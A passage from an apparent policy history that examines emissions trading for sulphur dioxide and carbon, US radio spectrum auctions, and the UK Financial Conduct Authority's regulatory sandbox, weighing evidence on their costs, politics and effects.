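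In 1990 the EPA forecast that the programme would cost $6.1 billion. By 1998 the utilities' own research institute estimated $1.7 billion, and Resources for the Future, an independent think tank, estimated $1.1 billion. The gap may only mean that the forecast was too high, so comparisons with other policies are more informative. Chan and colleagues report savings of 15 to 90 percent, a wide range because researchers compared the programme with different hypothetical rules over different years. The market did not keep costs to the minimum at first. One study estimated that they exceeded the cheapest possible solution by $280 million in 1995 and $339 million in 1996, partly because utilities had little experience of trading and state regulators distorted their choices.

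Some of the credit for the fall in emissions belongs to the railways. Congress deregulated rail freight rates in 1976 and 1980, and the cost of carrying low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern power stations fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. Emissions at the plants the programme would cover were already falling before it began. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one-third of the early reductions to cheaper freight and two-thirds to the programme. Cheaper coal would also have lowered the cost of a conventional rule, so the savings from trading look larger than they were. But a rule requiring scrubbers everywhere might have kept utilities from taking advantage of the coal.

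Schmalensee and Stavins put the programme's benefits at $59–116 billion a year, against costs of $0.5–2 billion. More than 95 percent of the benefits came from better human health, because sulphur dioxide forms fine particles that damage the lungs and heart. Lakes and forests, which the law was meant to protect, accounted for only about $0.5 billion. Mitchell had told the Senate during the debate that sulphates might be causing 50,000 premature deaths a year, so Schmalensee and Stavins go too far in calling the health benefits completely unanticipated. The White House analysts had left health out of their calculations.

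That speech appears in *The 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments*, a hostile assessment by Curtis Moore, who had been Republican counsel to the Senate's environment committee until 1989. Fourteen years after the law, Moore wrote, 41 percent of lakes in the Adirondack mountains of New York were still acidic. Of 600 power plants, 252 had increased their emissions, and one consultancy linked these increases to between 4,800 and 5,600 premature deaths in 2001. Moore attributed any savings to the lenient cap, since smaller cuts in pollution cost less. Trading had encouraged cheaper ways to remove one pollutant but not cleaner types of power station. He also thought that making pollution something to buy and sell had removed the stigma from releasing it.

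Some of these objections are stronger than others. The studies behind the 15–90 percent range compare trading with other ways of cutting the same pollution, so a lenient cap cannot explain the savings. The figure for deaths includes the plants that increased their emissions but not the larger cuts elsewhere, and Chan and colleagues found no significant local concentrations of pollution. On technology, both sides may be right. Scrubbers became cheaper and more effective, and some plants learned to mix in as much as 40 percent low-sulphur coal without major changes, but neither development produced a new kind of power station. Moore's objection to the size of the cut is the strongest, because if benefits exceeded costs more than fiftyfold, the cap was probably far too generous.

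### The collapse of the sulphur market

The 1990 law fixed the cap and gave the EPA no power to lower it as evidence of harm to health accumulated. President George W. Bush asked Congress for a tighter cap in 2002, but the bill died in committee in 2005. The EPA then tried to limit emissions further by regulation. Under its Clean Air Interstate Rule of 2005, plants in many eastern states would have to surrender three allowances for each ton instead of one. Allowances immediately became more valuable because firms could save old ones for use under the new rule.

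North Carolina, other states and several utilities sued. The Clean Air Act requires each state to prevent emissions that stop another state from meeting air standards. A national market cannot guarantee that, because an upwind plant may buy allowances instead of cutting its emissions. On 11 July 2008 a federal appeals court struck down the rule. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration appealed, and the rule that replaced it in 2011 allowed only limited trading between states.

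| Date | Price of a one-ton allowance | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| May 1992 | $250 | First sale |
| Early 1996 | $65 | Most plants cut more than the law required |
| 2004 auction | $273 | Traders expected a tighter cap |
| 2005 auction | $703 | The new rule was about to appear |
| 2005 peak | More than $1,200 | Hurricanes and rail failures disrupted fuel supplies |
| 11 July 2008 | $315, then $115 | The court struck down the rule |
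| 2012 auction | $0.56 | Direct limits on states had nearly ended demand |

The market failed as a legal arrangement, but the emissions it was meant to cut kept falling, now because of prescriptive rules. The simple theory of trading assumes that a ton of pollution does the same harm wherever it is emitted, which was never quite true of sulphur dioxide. Opponents took eighteen years to win in court on that point.

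### The climate bill of 2009

Carbon dioxide fits the theory better, because it mixes evenly through the atmosphere and warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. In 2007 John McCain, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama all supported a national carbon cap-and-trade scheme. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed one, the Waxman-Markey bill, by 219 votes to 212. Its supporters in the Senate gave up in July 2010.

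Opponents had renamed the instrument "cap-and-tax". Only 4 percent of House Republicans voted for the bill, compared with 87 percent for the clean air bill of 1990, although Republican administrations had developed pollution trading. Schmalensee and Stavins blame the polarisation of Congress and regard the instrument as "collateral damage" in a larger fight over climate policy. Other possible reasons are that the bill would have affected the whole economy instead of one industry, and that it would have auctioned 15 percent of the allowances at first and a growing share later, which some veterans of 1990 thought made it harder to pass. One vote is not enough to tell these causes apart. But despite a good record over more than a decade, the instrument was still attacked and lost the support of the party that introduced it.

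### Europe and the carbon markets of 2026

Other governments were meanwhile adopting the idea. Santiago in Chile started a trading programme for air pollution in 1992, and Los Angeles followed in 1993. The Los Angeles cap was initially well above actual emissions, so it had little effect for years. When demand for electricity jumped in 2000, the price of a one-ton credit for nitrogen oxides rose from $1,500 to $45,000 and emissions exceeded the cap. Plants then installed controls because of the high price, and emissions were back under the cap in 2001.

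Europe's conversion to emissions trading was more surprising. Wirth, by then the American negotiator on climate change, proposed tradable carbon permits in the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, citing the success of the Acid Rain Program. He recalled that the Europeans were "aghast" and thought the idea a cop-out. They accepted trading because the United States insisted. The United States then stayed out of the protocol, while the European Union adopted its own Emissions Trading System in 2003 and started it in 2005. Each member state divided its emissions limit among industries and then among individual plants, about 10,000 across the EU.

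This began as pressure from the United States, but that pressure cannot explain why Europe went ahead after the Americans had left. The designers drew on the sulphur programme, which suggests learning, but they also repeated one of its weaknesses, the free allocation of allowances. A power company that receives free allowances in a competitive market can still charge its customers for them, because using an allowance means giving up the money from selling it. Chan and colleagues cite the European system as evidence that free allocation can produce windfall profits. The problem was smaller in the United States in 1990, because regulators set electricity prices according to utilities' actual costs.

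Only five carbon taxes and trading systems were operating worldwide in 2005, according to Outlook Business' *Carbon Pricing Now Covers Two-Thirds of Global GDP* (2025). The World Bank's *Direct Carbon Pricing Covers Nearly One Third of Global Emissions* (2026) counts 87, which cover just over 29 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. They raised more than $107 billion for governments in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. The average price is nearly $21 a ton, about double what it was ten years earlier.

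There are slightly fewer trading systems than carbon taxes, but they cover most of the emissions that carry a price. The World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard* lists 40 trading systems and 47 carbon taxes. The International Carbon Action Partnership (ICAP 2026) counts 41 trading systems, which cover 26 percent of global emissions. Japan, India and Vietnam start national systems in 2026, and Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record $107bln in 2025* (2026) names Brazil and Turkey among the countries preparing policies. India's system covers seven sectors and about 490 industrial participants, which emit some 477 million tons a year, according to Down To Earth's *India among biggest new carbon markets* (2026).

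Not all of these systems are strictly cap-and-trade. ICAP distinguishes systems with an absolute cap from intensity-based ones, which limit emissions per unit of output. Like the older limits on emission rates, intensity-based systems don't control total emissions.

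## Case history: auctioning the radio spectrum

Spectrum auctions took almost twice as long as pollution allowances to become law, even though they were a smaller change. Station owners had been buying and selling their licences since the 1920s, so the government only had to start charging for the licences it gave away. How officials assigned licences, and what they got in return, helps explain the delay.

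### Four ways to assign a licence

Two stations that broadcast on the same frequency in the same town interfere with each other, so someone has to decide which of them may use it. Hazlett distinguishes four methods the United States has used to make that decision since 1912.

Under the Radio Act of 1912, the Department of Commerce protected whichever station had started using a frequency first. Commercial broadcasting grew up under this rule until July 1926, when Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, announced that he would no longer enforce it. For seven months stations could use any frequency they liked. Some went to court, and the Chicago Tribune won an order from an Illinois judge against a station encroaching on its own, WGN. Congress then passed the Radio Act of 1927, which ruled out private ownership of frequencies and set up a commission to license stations in the "public interest",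 a test that commercial broadcasters had suggested. Hazlett reports that the commission soon forced about 200 stations off the air, nearly a third of the total. Most of those removed were non-profit, with owners such as unions and universities.

The 1927 law introduced comparative hearings, in which applicants for the same licence tried to convince officials that they would serve the public best. The winner paid nothing. By 1965 the FCC had set two main aims for the hearings, the best practical service and the widest spread of control over the mass media, according to a federal appeals court ruling, *435 F.2d 68*. But applications for tightly defined licences tended to look alike. Evan Kwerel, an FCC economist, said on the agency's podcast that after one applicant promised to keep a spare transmitter running at all times, every later applicant promised one too.

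Kwerel never heard any allegation of corruption and remembers the hearings as slow and arbitrary. *FCC The Ups and Downs of Radio TV Regulation* (Ray, 1990) describes how Lyndon Johnson turned political and network connections into a broadcasting business worth more than $50 million. Both accounts could be accurate, since Kwerel didn't join the FCC until the 1980s.

The FCC held hearings for cellular telephone licences in the 30 largest markets between 1982 and 1984, then used lotteries for the other 1,408 licences until 1989. Each citizen could enter once per market, and entrants had to show that they could build and run a telephone network. By 1988 a firm could buy a complete application, including the engineering details, for $650. The nearly 400,000 applications weighed so much that an FCC warehouse storing them collapsed, according to Hazlett and colleagues. A group of dentists won the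 licence for rural Cape Cod and sold it as soon as the rules allowed. Telephone companies then had to buy the scattered licences, and the FCC estimated in 1992 that assembling two national networks had cost over $1 billion in brokers' fees alone.

Since 1994 the FCC has auctioned most new licences. Kwerel and Felker (1985) had argued that resale would usually bring a licence to the same eventual owner whichever method the agency used to assign it. In their view, the methods differed mainly in how much applicants and officials spent on the process, and auctions would be cheapest because having to pay for a licence would deter speculators.

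### Herzel, Coase and the defence of free licences

Leo Herzel got the idea of auctioning radio frequencies from Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control* (1944), a socialist book that explained how a state that owned everything could still use prices to allocate goods. Radio frequencies were already, in effect, state property, so Herzel proposed in 1951 that the government sell their use to the highest bidder. Coase found the FCC economist's reply to Herzel so "incredibly feeble" that it persuaded him Herzel was right.

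In a 1959 article, Coase disputed the Supreme Court's view that government had to control radio because frequencies were limited. Land and labour are also limited, he argued, and the price system allocates them. He also separated what a licence holder may do from who holds the licence, which the Court had treated as one question. However strictly the government regulates licence holders, it can choose them by auction.

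The more radical part of the article concerned interference. Suppose a taxi company's radio costs a neighbouring station $10,000 a year in lost advertising, and the company could move to another frequency for $4,000. If both own their rights, the station can pay the taxi company between $4,000 and $10,000 to move. If moving would cost $15,000, the interference continues, which is the better result. Coase wrote that the aim should be to maximise output, whereas regulators tried to minimise interference. In Reason's *Looking for Results* (1997), Coase recalled that he had at first doubted a market in frequencies could work, because the bargaining might cost too much. The early history of broadcasting, when stations were already establishing property rights, changed his mind.

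Defenders of free licences argued that broadcasters provided news, educational programmes and cheap political advertising in return for the airwaves, and that a regulator would lose control over them if it sold licences. Economists replied that the government could write such duties into a licence before auctioning it. They also pointed to studies showing that broadcasters seldom delivered the promised programmes.

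Hazlett thinks the economists missed a legal obstacle. The First Amendment protects the press, so Congress could not openly sell a licence on condition that its holder broadcast particular views or programmes. The Supreme Court nevertheless allowed some control of broadcasters in 1969, because far more people wanted licences than could have them. An auction would remove that excess demand, and with it the Court's reason for allowing control. A valuable free licence also gave officials informal influence, because a station that displeased them could fear trouble at renewal. People at the FCC called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". In Hazlett's view Congress had made no mistake, because politicians gained influence over programmes and established stations gained protection from new rivals.

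In *Radio Regulation Revisited*, Moss and Fein (2003) offer a more generous reading of the politicians' motives, arguing that legislators in the 1920s rejected private ownership because they feared a few owners would dominate political debate. Both readings give politicians a reason to resist auctions regardless of whether auctions work.

### Ridicule and refusals

The best-known evidence of ridicule is an account published decades later. Hazlett and colleagues take the question at the 1959 hearing, whether the proposal was "all a big joke", from a memoir that Coase published in 1993, 34 years after the hearing and the same year Congress approved auctions. Hazlett's *Demsetzian Efficiency in Spectrum* (2012) has the commissioner first ask, "Are you spoofing us?" These papers call the commissioner Philip Cross, while Flannery's *Commissioners of the FCC* (1995) lists a John S. Cross. The story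 is probably true in substance, but the exact words are uncertain.

After Glen Robinson, an FCC commissioner, revived the idea of auctions in 1977, his colleagues Hooks and Fogarty wrote in the FCC's official reports that its chances matched those of "the Easter Bunny in the Preakness", a famous horse race. In 1965 an FCC official had written that communications specialists almost unanimously thought that pricing frequencies was unworkable. The Rand Corporation, a research institute, commissioned a detailed plan from Coase and two other economists in 1962. It suppressed their 200-page report after a warning about the political consequences, and released it only in 1995.

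Hazlett lists 27 failed proposals to charge for spectrum. Legislators, agencies or presidents made 19 of them, so the idea had official support despite the ridicule. The main official proposals are listed below.

| Years | Who proposed it | What they proposed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929–32 | Senate, Federal Radio Commission, House | Annual fees, at first based on a station's power and hours | The House passed a bill, which failed in the Senate |
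| 1970–76 | FCC | Fees charged on its own authority | Courts made it repay the money, and Congress refused to authorise the fees |
| 1972–73 | Commerce Department, White House telecommunications office | Auctions, and an experiment within the public sector | No legislation |
| 1978–80 | Lionel Van Deerlin, chair of the House telecommunications subcommittee | Fees to support public broadcasting | Congress refused |
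| 1979–80 | President Carter, Commerce Department | Auctions | Congress refused |
| 1981–92 | FCC, White House budget office | Auctions, almost every year | Congress allowed only lotteries |
| 1987–89 | President Reagan's budgets | Revenue from auctions outside broadcasting | Congress refused |

The early proposals were for fees, and no government department backed auctions until 1972. Even so, auctions had two decades of official support before they became law. Opposition came mainly from the congressional committees that oversaw the FCC, while budget committees tended to favour auctions. John Dingell, who chaired the House commerce committee, introduced a bill in 1989 with a section headed "Prohibition of Spectrum Auction", although the FCC had no power to hold auctions at the time.

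### Mobile phones and the budget of 1993

Broadcasting gradually stopped being the FCC's main business. In 1967 the agency estimated, from operating costs, that broadcasting was about six times as large as mobile radio. By 1990 the Commerce Department valued all American radio and television licences at $11.5 billion, and cellular licences in the cities alone at $80 billion. Members of Congress had no need to influence the content of telephone calls, so free telephone licences did little for them. Meanwhile the lotteries had made the giveaway embarrassing. The first Bush administration mocked them in a video with footage of numbered balls from a television lottery draw.

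A new generation of mobile services was due for licensing when Bill Clinton became president in 1993. Clinton wanted new programmes, but a 1990 law required the government to match new spending with new revenue. Kwerel, who had argued for years that auctions would be more efficient, says revenue was the key factor. Clinton budgeted for $7.2 billion from auctions over five years. Dingell now supported the proposal, though in 1991 he had called White House budget officials "unthinking dunderheads" for making it. Congress authorised auctions in the Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1993 and ordered the FCC to start them within a year.

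Supporters also made concessions to opponents. The law exempted renewals of existing licences and covered only services that charge subscribers, which left out ordinary television and radio. It required the FCC to help small businesses, rural telephone companies and firms owned by women or members of minorities win some licences, which gave legislators a say in who benefited. Broadcasters had also just won a 1992 law that strengthened their position against cable television. Because they depended on the FCC to carry it out, they were badly placed to fight the agency over auctions.

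### Was the money enough?

Hazlett's general explanation has four parts: officials wanted to influence programmes, the Constitution barred them from doing so openly, services other than broadcasting grew, and politicians could enjoy the benefits of free licences while taxpayers bore the cost. The rival explanation is that Congress needed money.

The timing is evidence against a purely budgetary explanation. The deficit had been a national issue for a decade, and Reagan's budgets had proposed auction revenue three years running. The closest test came in September 1991, after the new spending rule had taken effect, when Senate Republicans proposed auctioning licences to pay for extra unemployment benefits and House Democrats removed the proposal. By 1993 the president was a Democrat, but Carter had been one too and had failed. Hazlett therefore adds that Clinton was unusually deferential to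 the committee chairs. This is plausible but rests on one episode. It is also not one of the four factors, which changed too slowly to explain why Congress acted that year.

Hazlett's theory better explains who had to pay. In 1996 the FCC was about to assign some 1,500 licences for digital television, worth between $12.5 billion and $70 billion. The FCC had already shown that auctions worked, and the government still had a deficit. But the Senate had voted 64 to 25 against a bill to auction these licences, the House voted 408 to 16 against another, and existing stations received them free. The need for money was therefore not enough to make Congress sell them. The Washington Post reported that the Senate majority leader, Bob Dole, had asked network executives why he should give them $40 billion when their coverage was hurting his ratings. Dole denied linking the licences to the coverage.

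Congress extended auctions to broadcasting in the budget law of 1997, but it exempted digital television and renewals, so there was little left to sell. The FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998) set the rules for the remainder. Revenue gave Congress a reason to act in 1993, and exempting broadcasters kept the strongest opponents from stopping it. This fits interest-group theory, except that no industry had led the campaign for auctions and the main organised beneficiary was the treasury.

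### How the auction works

Revenue was only one of the aims the law gave the FCC. The study *Auctioning the Airwaves* lists the rapid spread of new services, competition, efficient use of the spectrum and recovery of "a portion" of its value for the public. The law left the design of the auction to the agency. Sealed bids were the obvious choice, which the government already used for offshore oil. Kwerel filled the FCC's consultation paper with references to auction theorists, and the telephone companies responded by hiring economists.

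Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who later won a Nobel Prize, proposed the simultaneous multiple-round auction. All the licences are offered at once, bidding proceeds in rounds, and none is sold until a round passes with no new bid on any of them. Kwerel's superior did not want the FCC to be a "beta test site", so Kwerel looked for a sale small enough to manage but large enough to matter. FCC staff also tested the method before using it.

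Suppose three firms are bidding for two regional licences, North and South. Atlas needs only one licence and values North at $70 million and South at $60 million. Beacon wants only North and values it at $55 million. Cedar wants only South and values it at $35 million. Bidding on each licence opens at $10 million and rises in steps of $10 million. In each round, a firm without a leading bid makes the offer that would give it the largest gain.

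| Round | Leader for North | Leader for South | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Beacon, $10m | Cedar, $10m | Atlas also bids for North, but Beacon wins the tie by lot |
| 2 | Atlas, $20m | Cedar, $10m | Atlas bids again for North |
| 3 | Beacon, $30m | Cedar, $10m | Beacon replies |
| 4 | Beacon, $30m | Atlas, $20m | Atlas would gain $30m from North at $40m but $40m from South at $20m, so it switches |
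| 5 | Beacon, $30m | Cedar, $30m | Cedar replies |
| 6 | Atlas, $40m | Cedar, $30m | North is the better bargain for Atlas again |
| 7 | Beacon, $50m | Cedar, $30m | Beacon replies |
| 8 | Beacon, $50m | Atlas, $40m | Atlas returns to South |
| 9 | Beacon, $50m | Atlas, $40m | Cedar will not pay $50m, nobody bids, and the auction closes |

Beacon gets North and Atlas gets South. Together they value the licences at $115 million, the highest total any division could achieve, and they pay $90 million.

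If the government had sold North first, Atlas would have had to guess what South would cost later. If Atlas had bid up to its own valuation, it would have won North for $60 million, and Cedar would then have taken South unopposed for $10 million. The licences would have gone to firms that valued them at $105 million in total, and the government would have received $70 million. Atlas would have gained $10 million instead of $20 million. The simultaneous format lets firms compare prices and change their minds during the bidding.

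In real auctions the firms don't reveal their valuations, and some would rather watch than bid. The FCC therefore added an activity rule, under which a firm that stays out of the bidding can bid for fewer licences later. Firms that need several licences together still risk winning only some of them. If Atlas needed both North and South, it might win one and then find the other had become too expensive.

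### First sales and first defaults

The FCC's first auction opened on 25 July 1994 and closed four days later, after 47 rounds. It sold ten national licences for advanced paging services for $617 million. The services never made money, because mobile phones soon replaced pagers. But the sale went smoothly, and legislators who had opposed auctions began to claim credit for them. The mobile telephone sale of March 1995 took 112 rounds.

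Auctions were also faster than the older methods. According to figures the FCC gave Congress in 1997, the wait from application to licence averaged 720 days with hearings, 412 with lotteries and 233 with auctions. These averages cover different services and periods, so the method may not account for the whole difference. Kwerel and Strack (2001) also list speed, fairness and efficiency as advantages of auctions in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, though both worked for the FCC, which ran the auctions.

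The worst failure came from one of the concessions that had helped to pass the law. The FCC reserved 493 local mobile licences, known as the C block, for small businesses and let them pay in instalments. When bidding ended in May 1996, the winners had offered $9.27 billion after subtracting $874 million in defaults, more than twice what each comparable block had fetched the year before. Because little was due at the start, a bidder could gamble that licence values would rise and default if they fell. Several winners declared bankruptcy, and the FCC eased the payment terms to prevent more defaults. One of the bankrupt winners, NextWave, had won 63 licences for about $4.7 billion. The FCC cancelled its licences when it stopped paying, but in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled that bankruptcy law barred the cancellation. Meanwhile, much of the spectrum went unused for years.

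The auction worked as designed, but the credit terms made the winning bids unreliable. The defaults did not discredit auctions in general. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1997 that sales from 1994 through 1998 would raise $27 billion for the treasury, after allowing for the early results. By 2008 the FCC had held 73 auctions and collected $52.6 billion.

Television stations eventually joined the market on terms that suited their owners. In an auction that ended in 2017, stations named the prices they would accept for their frequencies, and mobile companies bid for the space. Kwerel and a colleague had proposed the idea in 2001, and Congress authorised it in 2012. The auction transferred only about a fifth of the television band, but it did so by paying the industry that had blocked auctions for decades.

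### New Zealand and the spread of auctions

New Zealand had started five years before the United States. Its Radiocommunications Act of 1989 created tradable rights to frequencies, lasting up to 20 years. The auctions were part of a larger programme in which the government sold state companies and removed controls across the economy. They included television frequencies from the start, which suggests that the American exemption for broadcasters was political rather than technical.

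The design worked badly. Firms submitted sealed bids, and the highest bidder paid the amount of the second-highest bid. In theory this encourages honest bids, since a winner's own offer doesn't set the price. But with few bidders, the second-highest bid could be very low. The economist John McMillan recorded in 1994 that one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. Anyone could see how much money the government had failed to collect, and it soon changed the rules so that winners paid what they had bid. New Zealand kept auctions and changed only the method, as the United States did after the C block.

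India also took bids for mobile licences before the United States did. After the FCC's sales succeeded, its format became the usual one elsewhere, although Kwerel admits that the agency kept using it after other countries had moved to newer designs. The sums attracted finance ministries. In 2000, for example, the British government raised £22.5 billion from five mobile licences. With so much money involved, it is hard to tell whether governments were learning from one another or just wanted the revenue. A few countries, including New Zealand and Guatemala, went further toward the ownership of frequencies that Coase had wanted.

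### Lapse and renewal

Congress had given the FCC authority to auction spectrum for a fixed term and extended that term several times. It let the authority expire on 9 March 2023, after the Senate failed to pass a short extension that the House had approved. The dispute was about frequencies that the military uses for radar, and none of the main participants wanted to bring back hearings or lotteries. The auctions stopped even though hardly anyone in Congress opposed them. An established instrument can still lapse if its legal authority has an end date and legislators disagree about something else.

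The prospect of revenue again helped to restore the auction authority. A December 2024 law allowed one auction to pay for removing Chinese equipment from American networks. The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 then renewed the general authority until 30 September 2034 and directed the government to find 800 megahertz of spectrum to sell. Its sponsors used the expected receipts, tens of billions of dollars, to offset part of the bill's cost.

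## Case history: regulatory sandboxes

British officials built the first regulatory sandbox without a new law, whereas Congress had held up spectrum auctions for decades by refusing to act. The government's chief scientific adviser proposed the sandbox in March 2015. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how British banks, insurers and brokers treat their customers, opened it to applicants in June 2016.

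### One firm's passage

A start-up called Laka wanted to sell bicycle insurance without a fixed premium. At the end of each month, customers would split the cost of that month's claims. If 1,000 cyclists claimed £12,000 between them, each would owe about £12. Laka couldn't legally sell this without the FCA's authorisation, and a start-up can spend heavily on getting authorised before it knows whether anyone will buy.

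A firm that wants to use the sandbox first sends the FCA a proposal for a test. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), which set out the design, lists five criteria. The product must belong to financial services, differ clearly from what is already on sale and offer consumers an identifiable benefit. The firm must also need a live test and have studied the product's risks and the rules that apply. The FCA received 69 applications in the first round and accepted 24.

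An accepted firm gets a case officer, and together they settle the size and length of the test, what the firm will measure and how it will protect customers. Laka received an "informal steer", a quick, non-binding opinion on which of its activities the law covered. It then applied for restricted authorisation, a licence to do only what the test requires. The restrictions are legally binding and can limit the number or type of customers. A firm must meet the same basic conditions as any other applicant, but the FCA applies them in proportion to the test. Until 2021 firms entered in groups called cohorts, each with a six-month test period.

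The FCA has three other tools, mainly for firms that already have a licence. It can give a firm guidance on how a rule applies to the test, and it will not act against a firm that follows the guidance. It can issue a no-action letter, promising not to punish the firm for the test if the firm keeps to the agreed terms, although customers can still sue. It can also waive a rule that the test would break if the rule is unduly burdensome or would miss its purpose, provided the waiver does not damage the FCA's objectives. It had no power to waive requirements that came from European Union law.

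Safeguards vary with the product. Laka capped its monthly charge, so customers knew the most they could owe each month, however many claims came in. Another firm promised to sell a customer's home within 90 days or lend the owner 95 percent of its value interest-free, and the FCA made it hold extra capital. Every firm needs a plan for ending its test early without harming customers.

After the test the firm reports its results, the FCA reviews them, and the firm decides whether to launch. A firm with a restricted licence must apply to have the restrictions lifted. Laka did so, and by 2019 it was selling its insurance on a larger scale. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) covers the first two cohorts, in which nine of the 50 accepted firms never started a test. Another firm ended its test because too few customers signed up. Some firms could not test because banks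 refused to give them accounts. Firms that wanted to underwrite insurance themselves often could not meet the requirements even for a small trial, and had to work with an established insurer.

### From the financial crisis to the first cohort

After the 2008 financial crisis, Parliament abolished the Financial Services Authority, which had supervised the banks, and divided its work between two new bodies. One of them, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened in 2013 with a duty to promote competition. In October 2014 it launched Project Innovate, a service that advised firms with new products on the rules. Christopher Woolard, an FCA director, recalled meeting a start-up that had spent six months and half a million pounds trying to work out which rules applied to it.

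Also in 2014 the chancellor, George Osborne, asked the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, to review financial technology, or fintech. Walport's *FinTech Futures* recommended in March 2015 that regulators let firms pilot new ideas with real customers. According to the government's *Science advice driving innovation* (2025), Osborne took up the recommendation in that month's Budget and told the FCA to develop it. The FCA published its sandbox design in November 2015 and named the first firms a year later, including HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*.

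The crisis therefore led to the regulator and its duty to promote competition. But the sandbox did not come from a crisis under the earlier definition, which requires the people who act to name the event. In 2015 officials justified the sandbox by the £20 billion a year that British fintech earned and by the risk that innovative firms would go elsewhere. If anything, a crisis blamed partly on lax supervision was a reason not to relax rules.

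The regulatory sandbox was not very strange. *Trying things in a 'sandbox' is not as daft as it sounds* (Moore, 2015), in the Independent, called it "a silly name for what could be a sensible idea". *Regulatory curios* (Hamblin, 2015) compared it to cat litter and counted 164 uses of "sandbox" in the FCA's 22-page paper. Both mainly mocked the name. The chancellor backed the sandbox within weeks of the first proposal, although it had no working example and no bill in Parliament.

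### The comparison with clinical trials

Walport borrowed the idea from medicine, where regulators license small trials of new treatments before they go on general sale. *FinTech Futures* listed the elements to copy, including ethical approval, an agreed protocol, a provisional licence and close oversight.

The FCA adopted most of this but rejected informed consent as a general rule. It reasoned that customers who know they are in a test may behave differently and that cautious ones would stay out, so the results would be misleading. It also thought less experienced customers might not understand which rights they were giving up. The FCA chose to agree protections case by case, and was willing to consider tests on customers who did not know about them if the safeguards were good enough.

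Researchers testing a drug also usually give it to patients chosen at random and compare them with others who did not get it, while many sandbox firms only want to know whether customers will sign up or the technology will work. Some sandbox tests did include a comparison. When HSBC and a start-up called Pariti tried an app with automatic savings rules, its users saved around 20 percent more than similar customers outside the trial. But in most cases a successful test shows that a firm can run its product safely on a small scale, which is much less than a drug trial has to show.

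### Spread

By November 2020 there were 73 sandboxes in 57 countries. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) gives the same figures for 2021. The FCA reports in *10 Year Anniversary*, which marks a decade since Project Innovate, that more than 95 other regulators have copied its sandbox.

These totals count different things. One country can have several sandboxes, as in the United States, where many states run their own. Some countries copied only part of the British design, dropping its requirement that the product benefit consumers. The total also depends on whether it includes schemes outside finance, such as the British energy regulator's, or sandboxes for AI. Who came first also depends on what counts as a sandbox. The American consumer finance regulator proposed a policy of no-action letters in October 2014, a year before the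 FCA published its design, and such letters are one of the FCA's sandbox tools.

Governments adopted sandboxes before they could know whether the schemes worked. Several other countries opened theirs in 2016, the same year as Britain. The FCA first reported results in October 2017, and the first study of the effect on investment appeared in November 2020, when 57 countries already had sandboxes. Imitation of a respected regulator and competition between financial centres fit these dates better than learning from results, which cannot explain the early spread.

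The FCA also promoted its methods abroad. In March 2016, before its own sandbox had opened, it signed the first of 11 cooperation agreements, with Australia's securities regulator. In 2019 it helped launch a network of regulators that planned joint tests across borders. The network chose eight firms for the first tests but did not go ahead with them.

### Do firms benefit?

In the regulator's own evaluation, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019), 76 percent of the first cohort were still active in Britain about two years later, compared with 57 percent of the firms the regulator had turned down. Insurance brokers and payment firms in the sandbox got authorisation in about 60 percent of the usual time, not counting the weeks of help they received before applying.

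The survival figures suffer from selection bias because the FCA chose which firms to admit. If half of all applicants would survive two years without help, and officials could pick a group in which three-quarters would, the admitted firms would survive more often than the rest even if the sandbox did nothing. The groups were also small, with 24 firms in one and 45 in the other, so chance alone would produce a gap this wide about one time in ten. The FCA acknowledged that it often had no clear comparison and could not prove that its support had caused the better outcomes.

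Researchers have tried to do better by using the cohorts' different entry dates. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) uses data on the capital British fintech firms raised between 2014 and 2019. In this kind of staggered-entry design, researchers compare the change in a firm's fundraising after it enters with the change over the same months at firms that entered later or never did. This removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of booms that lift all of them. Entry was followed by a 15 percent increase in the capital a firm raised and a 50 percent relative increase in its probability of raising any, so a 10 percent chance would become 15 percent. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and took out more patents.

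Smaller and younger firms gained most, more of the money came from first-time and foreign investors, and firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less. This is what one would expect if the sandbox mainly reassured investors who knew little about the firm and guided managers who knew little about the rules. But the study's design cannot rule out that the gains came from timing, because a firm is ready for a live test at about the stage when it would be looking for investors anyway.

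Hellmann and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the firms themselves, that the sandbox does more to identify strong firms than to improve them. They matched each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up founded in the same year and industry, which gave them 46 pairs with annual accounts and 38 with fundraising records. The sandbox firms had about twice as many employees on average and raised money in 17 percent of quarters, against 13 percent for the others. But the sandbox firms' performance did not improve after they entered. Comparing firms already in the sandbox with those that entered later gave similar results.

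Hellmann and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to method, since Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entry to vary with a firm's characteristics. Small samples are unlikely to explain all of it. Sandbox firms had raised money in about 20 percent of quarters before entry, so a 50 percent increase would add 10 percentage points. The margin of error in Hellmann's main estimate allows for an increase of about 6 points at most. Neither study used firms admitted at random. If the FCA had more suitable applicants than it could handle, it could settle the question by admitting firms by lottery.

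Hellmann and colleagues also looked at firms outside the sandbox. After a firm entered, its industry tended to have more new start-ups two to three quarters later, and more firms raising money after four. One possible reason is that others can copy a solution once the regulator has accepted it. They call these results strong evidence of a wider benefit, which seems overstated, because they tested several time lags and only a few gave clear results. A growing industry would also attract both sandbox applicants and other founders.

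None of these studies measured whether customers were better off.

### Criticisms and replies

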